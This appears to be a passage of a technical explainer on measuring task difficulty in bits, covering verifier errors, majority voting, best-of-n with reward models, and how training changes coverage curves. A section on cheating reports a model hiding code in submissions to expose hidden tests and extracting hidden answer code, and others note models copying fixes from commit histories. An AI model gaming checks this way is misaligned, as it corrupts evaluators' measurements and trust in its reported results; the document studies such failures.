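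A checker's score can also fall when it is tested again on a better model. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers tasks in which an attempt must meet two conditions, such as having the required format and the right answer, with a separate checker for each. Suppose developers grade the format checker by how often it ranks a fully successful attempt above a failed one. Once the model nearly always gets the format right, nearly all failures have the right format but the wrong answer, and a format checker cannot distinguish those from successes. If a share q of failures has the right format, even a perfect format checker scores only 1 − q/2.

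In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiment on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, further training raised the share of well-formatted attempts from 42% to 98%. The format checker's grade fell from 0.92 to 0.51, which is close to guessing, although it still ranked successes above badly formatted answers 99.5% of the time. Retraining a checker in response to such a drop can make it worse, because the new data contain few of the failures it should catch. They recommend testing each checker on a collection of those failures and keeping them in its training data.

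### Correct programs that fail

Brown and colleagues found the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions, in two of their benchmarks. CodeContests supplies a list of correct solutions with each problem. For 35 of the 122 test problems with Python 3 solutions, at least one listed solution failed the problem's tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests were made by automatically changing existing inputs, which sometimes broke the rules in the problem statement, for instance by supplying a zero where the statement specified a positive number.

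Some tests reject correct programs whose output differs from the expected one, though a model can still pass them by luck. If one correct program in eight produces the expected output, the problem looks three bits harder than it is. If none does, it looks impossible however many attempts the model makes.

In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had flaky tests, which can give different results on the same program. Two of these issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the elements, but some of the model's solutions did not, so they passed only when the elements happened to be in the expected order.

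Strict tests distort results most among the tasks that seem hardest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. The rest of the flawed problems had other faults.

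One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. If a model that has otherwise fixed the problem would choose that name once in 256 attempts, the tests add eight bits to the problem's apparent difficulty. A model that remembers the original fix does not need to guess the name. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not, and the model recalled it from a later version's release notes. In such cases the number of bits falls because the model has seen the answer, even if it is no better at programming.

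The audit provides little evidence about lax tests because it covered only problems that o3 sometimes failed. If a test suite had accepted wrong programs in all 64 runs, the problem would not have been in the sample.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer inspection. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a separate review by software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Most of the faults would make tasks look too hard, but the agents and engineers also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass, the agents in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%.

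The best reported pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Both reviews found faults other than lax tests in about 23% to 25% of the tasks. If those tasks were impossible to pass, scores could not exceed about 77%, so models must have passed at least some of them. Good guesses or knowledge of the original fixes could explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

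### Lucky answers in mathematics

Lucky guesses also limit the difficulty that a final-answer checker can measure. If attempts with faulty reasoning end equally often on each of 1,000 integers, no problem can appear to need more than about ten bits. A problem that needs 15 bits to solve by valid reasoning would appear to need 9.9, and only 3% of the accepted attempts would contain valid reasoning. If faulty attempts tend to end on small numbers, the limit is lower for problems with small answers. Pythia-160M's curve on competition mathematics extends to 13.3 bits, so its upper end may be weak evidence about reasoning.

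The 105 correct GSM8K answers that Brown and colleagues graded by hand provide some evidence about guessing on easier problems. The reasoning was valid in all 30 answers to problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually solved, and in 55 of 60 answers to problems it solved between 10% and 75% of the time. Of the five problems with success rates below 10%, one was the problem with the wrong answer key, and on the other four the reasoning was valid in 11 of 12 answers. Guessing was uncommon on most of these problems, but 12 answers are too few to rule out a guessing rate of one in three on the hardest, and results on primary-school problems are weak evidence about competition mathematics.

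The 8B model sometimes matched the key on the problem whose answer key is wrong, so that problem counted as solved. Its number of bits measures how rarely a model makes a particular mistake. Answer checkers can also reject correct work. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognize only some of the valid answers.

### Attempts that cheat

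A false positive can also come from a model that exploits the checker. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

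METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

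Estimates in bits also depend on whether cheating counts as success. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a task, a model solves it honestly five times, cheats successfully 60 times and fails 35 times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 5% and the task needs 4.3 bits. If it counts as success, the rate is 65% and the task needs 0.6 bits. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives five successes in 40, or exactly three bits, but this assumes that the model would have solved the task at the same rate in the attempts where it cheated if it hadn't cheated. Blocking the exploit and sampling again would test this directly.

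## Experiments with learned scores and majority votes

Many tasks have neither a test suite nor an answer key. On these tasks, users who sample repeatedly usually choose among the attempts by ranking them with a learned score or by taking the most common final answer. In most experiments, both methods fail to pick a correct attempt on many of the problems where a large sample contains one.

### Coverage and selected accuracy

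Brown and colleagues tested three methods for selecting an answer from 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, even if fewer than half the attempts gave it. Best-of-n scores each attempt with a reward model, ArmoRM, and returns the answer from the highest-scoring attempt. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all attempts with the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

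Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, a range of 6.6 bits, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, or 2.3 percentage points per bit. The selection method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%, or 0.14 points per bit. All three selection methods levelled off at around 100 attempts on both MATH and the easier GSM8K, and also for the 70B version of the model.

A curve of selected accuracy therefore can't replace a coverage curve as a measure of difficulty. If we read the flat stretch near 41% as coverage, we would conclude that more than half of the problems were impossible or needed well over 13 bits, although the model had solved nearly all of them. Correct attempts may still be recognizable despite the flat stretch, because most of the hand-graded GSM8K answers contained sound reasoning that a better selector could detect.

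### The ceiling on voting

Bay and Yearick prove that the accuracy of majority voting approaches a fixed limit as the number of attempts grows. Each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the base distribution, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. The limit on a benchmark is therefore the share of problems for which that answer is correct.

On some problems, more attempts make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right about 25% of the time with 11 attempts and about 2% of the time with 101, while coverage rises from 40% with one attempt to almost 100%.

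The number of bits a vote uses, measured over final answers, also levels off. If the most common answer has probability q, a large vote returns it every time, for a divergence of −log2 q. For example, if the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 30%, the vote uses 1.7 bits, whether it counts a thousand attempts or a million. If the correct answer has a probability of 10%, the task needs 3.3 bits, but the vote will never return that answer.

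A large vote always solves tasks that need less than one bit, because the correct answer then has more than half the probability. It can solve harder tasks only if the errors are spread across different answers. For a ten-bit task, every wrong answer would have to be rarer than one in 1,024, which requires more than a thousand different wrong answers.

Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling on voting in the same Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct records that they used to test whether attempts are independent. With 256 attempts per problem, coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority because the errors were scattered. The errors were not scattered very widely, though, since the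 median effective number of answers per problem (one divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities) was about 13. On a problem with that median value, the most common answer has a probability of at least 1/13, so a vote can't find a correct answer that is less likely than that, which is one that needs more than 3.7 bits.

The gap was smaller on GSM8K. In Brown and colleagues' records for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, voting levelled off at 87% and coverage reached 100%.

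Weighting the votes by a learned score changes the ceiling but doesn't remove it. With many attempts, an answer's total is proportional to its probability multiplied by its average score. A correct answer with a probability of 1/1,024 beats a wrong answer with a probability of 1/4 only if its average score is more than 256 times as high.

### How a learned score overrates rare outputs

Best-of-n can select a rare answer, because a single attempt with a high enough score beats all the others. That attempt may win because it is good or because the reward model scores it too highly. Larger batches contain both better attempts and more severely overscored ones.

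Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested selection by learned scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then drew n responses from a GPT-3 model, picked the one that a smaller reward model scored highest, and recorded that response's gold score.

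As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted its gain over a single response with

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence in nats, and α and β are positive constants for a given reward model. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well.

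The gain peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the divergence.

If α = 4β, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats (5.8 bits), which takes about 147 responses. The first nat takes about six responses and provides three quarters of the maximum gain. At 16 nats, or about 24 million responses, the selected response is on average no better than a random one.

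Random noise in the score explains only part of this curve. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any rise in the score then reflects higher quality, and a given improvement in quality takes about twice as many bits as it would without noise. But expected quality never falls, because it still rises with the score.

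Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may give its highest score to an answer that is far too long. They found that β, which determines how soon the gain peaks and how fast it then falls, was smaller for larger reward models.

The size of the model being sampled mattered less. With the same reward model, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. This suggests that the number of bits of optimization a score allows before results get worse depends mainly on the score, although two model sizes are not much evidence. The gold scorer was also a reward model, so its scores may agree with those of the smaller reward models more than human judgments would.

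### When best-of-n gets worse

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail when used to pick the best of many attempts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* using the score's mean squared error under the base distribution, ε². Suppose quality and score both range from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.001. The score could be exact for 99.9% of outputs and give a 1 to the other 0.1%, whose quality is 0. The chance that a batch contains at least one of these bad outputs is about 1% for ten attempts and 63% for 1,000.

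Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from best-of-n grows roughly as ε times the square root of the number of attempts. Too few attempts also cause a loss, because the batch may contain nothing good. The best number of attempts balances these two losses, but it depends on the prompt and on the size of the score's errors, which a user seldom knows.

Huang and colleagues also show that any method that relies on the score has a worst-case loss of at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), where C is the average factor by which the distribution of outputs a user would ideally return raises the outputs' base probabilities. They call C "coverage", but it is not pass@k.

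If the ideal is to return correct outputs in the same proportions as the model produces them, C is 1/p, or 1,024 for a ten-bit task. A mean squared error of 1/1,024, equal to the task's success rate, can then lower quality by a quarter of its full range. The mean squared error therefore has to be far smaller than the success rate, just as a pass/fail checker's false positives have to be much rarer than correct attempts.

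To avoid the decline, Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It sets a threshold λ and multiplies the probability of each output with score r by

(r − λ)/β,

or by zero if the score is below λ. Here β is a constant that the user chooses, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curve. The method first draws a batch of attempts to find the λ at which these factors average one. It then goes through attempts in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first one accepted.

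This limits how much a single overrated output can gain. If scores range from 0 to 1, no factor can exceed 1 + 1/β, so the divergence is at most log2(1 + 1/β) bits. With β = 0.01, the limit is 6.7 bits, and extra attempts do not raise it. Best-of-n has no such limit, because the number of attempts determines both how likely the batch is to contain a good output and how strongly selection favors high scores.

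Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism, using up to 8,192 attempts per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. With OASST, the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, about as much as InferenceTimePessimism did. Across three task sets, InferenceTimePessimism usually did better, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting of β but fixed the number of attempts for best-of-n.

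So a batch that permits 13 bits does not always cause a decline. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-n did well here because any correct final answer counts as a full success on these tasks. The loss could be larger if the grading also covered the quality of the reasoning.

### One checker at several levels of error

The reward models compared in these experiments differ in many ways at once. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) instead degraded a single checker in steps and applied each version to the same attempts. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. The exact checker compared final answers with the answer key. The degraded versions reversed a random 10%, 30% or 50% of its verdicts, and another version checked only whether the response had the required format.

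The last column of the table gives the share of the possible improvement, from 20.9% to 77.2%, that each method achieved.

| Selection from 32 attempts | Questions answered correctly | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 1% |
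| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | under 1% |
| No selection | 20.9% | 0% |

With the exact checker, accuracy equals coverage at 32 attempts. Reversing a tenth of the verdicts removes almost half of the gain, because wrong attempts far outnumber correct ones on hard questions. For a question that needs five bits, only 22.5% of the attempts accepted by this noisy checker would be correct. If every question had the average success rate of 20.9%, 70% of accepted attempts would be correct, well above the measured 53.1%.

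The last two degraded checkers are equally useless, but they use different numbers of bits. The checker with half of its verdicts reversed accepts a random half of all possible responses. Its verdict on a given response never changes, so choosing an accepted response uses one bit without making a correct answer more likely. The format check accepts about 94% of this model's responses, so it uses only about 0.09 bits.

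Hou also trained the model with rewards from these checkers. Reversing 10% of the verdicts did not measurably harm training, probably because training averages over many verdicts while selection depends on the verdict for a single attempt. A checker can therefore be good enough for training but poor for selection. These reversals were random, though. A learned score's errors tend to favour particular kinds of output, and averaging would not remove that bias.

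### Combining weak checkers

Better selectors can recover much of the unused coverage. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines the outputs of up to 33 reward models and language-model judges, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule in odds form. If the checkers' errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, as with a single checker, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Weak judges can then provide strong evidence together. Suppose twelve independent judges each accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If all twelve accept an answer to a ten-bit task, its odds of being correct rise to about even.

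Weaver estimates t and f with very few labelled answers. It first turns all scores into accept or reject verdicts and discards checkers that seem too weak. A small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, gives the share of correct answers, π. For two checkers with independent errors, the covariance of their verdicts is

π(1 − π)(t₁ − f₁)(t₂ − f₂).

Three checkers give three covariances, which are enough to find t − f for each checker if most do better than chance. Each checker's overall acceptance rate then gives t and f separately. Weaver fits all the pairs at once. The method's weak point is its assumption of independence. Two checkers that make the same mistakes agree often, so they appear more accurate than they are.

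Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. All the task sets except MATH500 are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. The last column gives the share of the gap between voting and coverage that Weaver closed.

| Task set | One attempt | Majority vote | Weaver | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 67% |
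| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 74% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 91% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 90% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 79% |

The weights appear to matter a lot. An unweighted average of the ten top-ranked reward models on a public leaderboard reached only 69.1%, barely better than a single attempt. In tests with up to 1,024 attempts per question, Weaver also kept improving as the number of attempts rose, unlike voting.

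Weaver's results don't show that it can find very rare correct answers. The model's first attempt was right 68% of the time on average, so many of these questions need less than one bit. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble choosing a correct answer on AIMO 2024, a harder set of mathematics problems, because correct answers were so rare. Adding checkers also brought diminishing returns, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. In one variant, they grouped questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers and fitted separate weights to each group, but a user without labels would not normally know this ratio.

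### Bits spent without progress

Selection can change a model's output distribution by many bits but improve its success rate only modestly. Suppose a model succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, and choosing the best of 1,024 by a fine-grained learned score raises this to 40%. The distribution of selected outputs diverges from the model's original distribution by about 8.6 bits. The smallest divergence that could produce this improvement is the binary divergence d(0.4‖0.25), or about 0.08 bits. The other 8.5 bits come from preferring some correct outputs over other correct ones, and some wrong outputs over other wrong ones, perhaps for their length or style.

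Selection can also make the correct answer less likely. In the earlier example, where 60% of samples give the same wrong answer, a majority vote over many samples applies 0.74 bits of selection to the final answers and lowers the success rate from 40% to zero.

The ratio of progress to bits also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning makes less progress than best-of-n for the same small divergence, and Gao and colleagues found that it also took more divergence to push the gold score past its peak. The two methods gave much more similar results when compared at equal learned scores instead of equal divergence. Changing a model's outputs in ways unrelated to the score adds divergence without improving the outputs, and a small, well-chosen change can improve them a lot. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using divergence to compare how much different methods optimize, although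 it gave consistent curves within each method.

The number of bits a selector uses therefore limits how often it can succeed but does not show how often it actually succeeds. On a ten-bit task, a selector that uses two bits can succeed at most about 29% of the time. One that uses 13 bits could succeed every time, but it could also never succeed if the score ranks a rare kind of wrong answer highest.

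## How the count changes with the model that does the sampling

The number of bits depends on both the task and the base distribution, so each model has its own coverage curve on the same benchmark. When only the sampler changes, the difference between two curves measures how much a larger model, a new prompt or further training changes the number of bits needed.

### Sideways shifts within a model family

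Brown and colleagues noticed that the coverage curves of models from one family have similar slopes on a logarithmic axis but rise at different numbers of attempts. To compare the shapes, they shifted each curve left until its coverage at one attempt matched the highest single-attempt coverage in its family. The shifted curves nearly coincided, even away from the point where the shift forces them to meet. Within a family, going from one level of coverage to another therefore takes about the same multiple of attempts for every model.

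If every task needs three more bits from a small model than from a large one, the small model's success rate on each task is an eighth of the large model's. Only when successes are rare does this mean that the small model needs eight times as many attempts for the same coverage, which puts its curve three doublings to the right. If the large model solves a task 90% of the time and the small one needs one more bit, the small one succeeds 45% of the time, and two attempts give it a 70% chance, not the 90% that the large model has with one.

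A sideways shift is also unreliable where the curves are nearly flat. In the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 results listed by Leang and colleagues, the smaversion needed 8,192 attempts to prove about as much of MiniF2F as the larger version proved with 32, a shift of eight bits. But the smaller version proved 75.6% of the theorems within 32 attempts, so most of those have a difficulty below about five bits for it and cannot be eight bits easier for the larger version. The shift comes from the roughly 7% of theorems that separate the two versions at 32 attempts.

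The size of a shift determines whether a larger model is worth the extra computation. An attempt by Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes roughly nine times as much computation as one by the 8B version, so the larger model must save about three bits to match the smaller one for the same total computation. Brown and colleagues found that, at equal computation, the 8B model always had higher coverage on MiniF2F, GSM8K and MATH, while the 70B model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests. The larger model's advantage was therefore below about three bits on the first three task sets and usually above that on CodeContests.

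Curves with different slopes rule out a uniform shift. If one model needs half as many bits as another on every task, its curve is compressed horizontally and rises faster. If two curves cross, neither model is better on every task, because a model with a higher success rate on each task would have higher coverage at every number of attempts.

When coverage is plotted against log2 k, the area between two curves equals the mean difference in log2 of the number of attempts needed to first solve a task. This is within one bit of the mean difference in bits needed. If the curves cross, the areas on opposite sides of the crossing count with opposite signs.

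### Temperature, prompts and mixtures

Changing the temperature can make coverage curves cross even if the model stays the same. Suppose a solution depends on one choice between two tokens. Halving the temperature squares the odds. If the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the right token, they become 16 to 1, and the task goes from 0.32 bits to 0.09. If they are 4 to 1 against it, the task goes from 2.3 bits to 4.1. If most tasks are of the first kind, the lower temperature therefore solves more tasks with a single attempt, but it can solve fewer with a large batch, because tasks of the second kind now need more attempts.

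A prompt that fixes a common fault can make every task easier by about the same amount. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiment on GSM8K, training raised the share of well-formatted attempts from 42% to 98%. If formatting is independent of getting the answer right, that alone makes every task 1.2 bits easier, and a clearer prompt could have the same effect without training. A prompt that recommends a method affects tasks less evenly, because it makes tasks that require a different method harder.

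A user who doesn't know which setting suits a task can divide the attempts among several. With m settings used equally often, the average success rate is at least 1/m of the best one, so the mixture needs at most log2 m bits more than the best setting. For the twelve temperatures that Wu and colleagues tried, this limit is 3.6 bits. If two models' curves cross, dividing attempts equally between them is a reasonable precaution, since it adds at most one bit to the better model's count on any task.

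### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts each training problem several times, and training then raises the probability of attempts that passed the checker and lowers the probability of those that failed. This usually improves single-attempt accuracy a great deal. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

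Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to the competition problems of AIME24. They also tested models on code and on problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. They also tested two trained models known for strong results on AIME24, which led their base models by nearly 30 points with few attempts but fell behind with more.

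In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
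| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

If the curves were straight between these points, the final model would fall behind the base model after about 160 attempts on the training problems and about 75 on the test problems. The average reduction, calculated from the area between the curves, would be about 1.2 bits on the training problems and 0.5 on the test problems, ignoring any changes beyond 256 attempts. As training continued from step 150 to step 450, single-attempt accuracy on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points, while coverage at 256 attempts fell by 4.4.

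The crossing was less consistent when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. On MATH500, another set of competition problems, all six trained models were still slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, solving 96.4% to 97.4% of the problems against 96.2%. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six matched or narrowly beat the base model. These differences are too small to be strong evidence either way, but they show that reinforcement learning does not always produce a visible loss within 256 attempts.

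Lists of solved problems are closer to a direct test, because they show which tasks each model solved. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Among about fifty programming problems from LiveCodeBench, training lost four and gained one. Some changes are bound to be chance. If a problem needs exactly as many bits as the batch permits, then almost half the time only one of two batches from the same model will solve it. But chance should produce gains as often as losses, and the combined result of eight losses and one gain would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

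Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models lost coverage only because their outputs had become less random. They raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were about as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Their sampler may have exaggerated the losses, because at each step it kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%. If training raises the top token's probability from 90% to 96%, the sampler removes all the alternatives, and a solution that needs one of them can no longer be sampled.

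### Correct answers and valid reasoning

The base model's late successes might be lucky answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the low-success problems that remained, the base model had a valid solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six. The coverage curves for all 18 problems were similar to those for the full set.

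These checks found at least one valid solution by the base model for most of those problems, but they didn't measure how often it produces one. Suppose ten of 1,024 attempts give the right answer and only one of those ten has valid reasoning. The problem needs 6.7 bits if only the answer counts and ten if the reasoning must also be valid. If training raises the share of correct answers that have valid reasoning, the base and trained models' curves will cross later, or not at all, when only valid solutions count. Testing this requires grading the reasoning in every correct attempt.

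### New skills or sharper steps

Other researchers have found no crossing, sometimes because they stopped early. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with seven to nine billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their base models up to 16 attempts, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. The authors interpret the wide gaps as evidence of new reasoning ability. But 16 attempts correspond to only four bits, and most of the crossings Yue and colleagues report occur at higher attempt counts.

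In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training can create a new ability by making familiar steps more reliable. If a problem has five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising each step to 70% raises the total to 17%. The problem's difficulty falls from 8.7 bits to 2.6, or about 1.2 bits per step. The drop is larger for longer problems, so this kind of training makes the coverage curve steeper instead of just shifting it.

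Wang and colleagues invented problems in four algebraic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on the whole chain well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. After training, the models also solved some problems that they had failed on every attempt before.

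Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the threshold. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if 128 attempts all fail, which at 95% confidence means a success rate below about 2.3%, or more than 5.4 bits. They treat it as solvable at a success rate of one in eight, or three bits. By this rule, the 8.7-bit problem in their example would usually be beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues would usually count it as something the base model could already do, because 1,024 attempts would solve it 92% of the time. Both descriptions are consistent with a drop from 8.7 bits to 2.6. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar middle position, that training mostly sharpens selection on tasks the base model can solve and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence.

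The number of bits a task needs before training does not determine how many it will need afterward. Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) took two checkpoints (saved versions) of the OLMo model that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. Even random rewards raised a checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Since random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, the improvement must have drawn on abilities the model already had.

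### Why training makes some tasks harder

Training teaches a model little about tasks it almost never solves. Yue and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem at each step, so a ten-bit problem, with a success rate of 1/1,024, would produce a success in fewer than 1% of these sets of eight. Decugis and colleagues show that, in a common version of the method, a problem's influence on training is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. This influence is largest when p is one half and about 250 times smaller when p is 1/1,024. The success rate on a ten-bit problem therefore changes mainly as a side effect of training on easier problems.

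That side effect can raise or lower the number of bits a problem needs. Suppose a hard problem requires an unusual approach that the model tries in one attempt out of 16, and the approach works a quarter of the times the model tries it. The problem then needs six bits. Training on easier problems might improve the model's algebra, so that the unusual approach works half the time, but also make the model try it only once in 256 attempts because it favors its usual approach more strongly. The problem would then need nine bits. The same training lowers the number of bits needed for a problem that the usual approach can solve.

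Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to maximizing the average reward, which can rise even when a model gets worse at some problems, as long as it improves more on others. They found that training could weaken even single-step skills.

Decugis and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to how much weight training gives to successes and failures. Correct solutions resemble one another, so reinforcing them concentrates the model on a few ways of answering. Giving failures more weight keeps the outputs random for longer, but eventually confines the changes in the model's parameters largely to one direction, and coverage at 100 attempts drops. Randomness of outputs alone did not predict coverage, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' temperature test. Decugis and colleagues' method, FADE, adjusts the weight given to successes and failures during training, and it gave the best combination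 of accuracy and diversity among the methods they compared.

More exploration during training also seems to help. When Yue and colleagues increased the training attempts per problem from 8 to 32, coverage at 128 attempts improved slightly, though the base model still overtook the trained one. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because the stronger model supplied solutions that the smaller one would rarely have found.

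### FrontierMath from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 problems from Tiers 1 to 3, and 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

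| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

These curves cross between two and four runs. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Tool access changes the base distribution as much as training does, and here it mainly helped with problems that required obscure knowledge.

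GPT-5's gain per doubling shrank from 5.4 points to 1.5, and Epoch AI guessed that its coverage would level off below 50%. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten of the 125 problems that no system had solved. All 1,000 attempts failed, but they covered only ten problems, so at 95% confidence, up to a quarter of the 125 could still have been solved with 100 more attempts each. Counting every run of every model, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that rerunning those models would never raise this above 70%.

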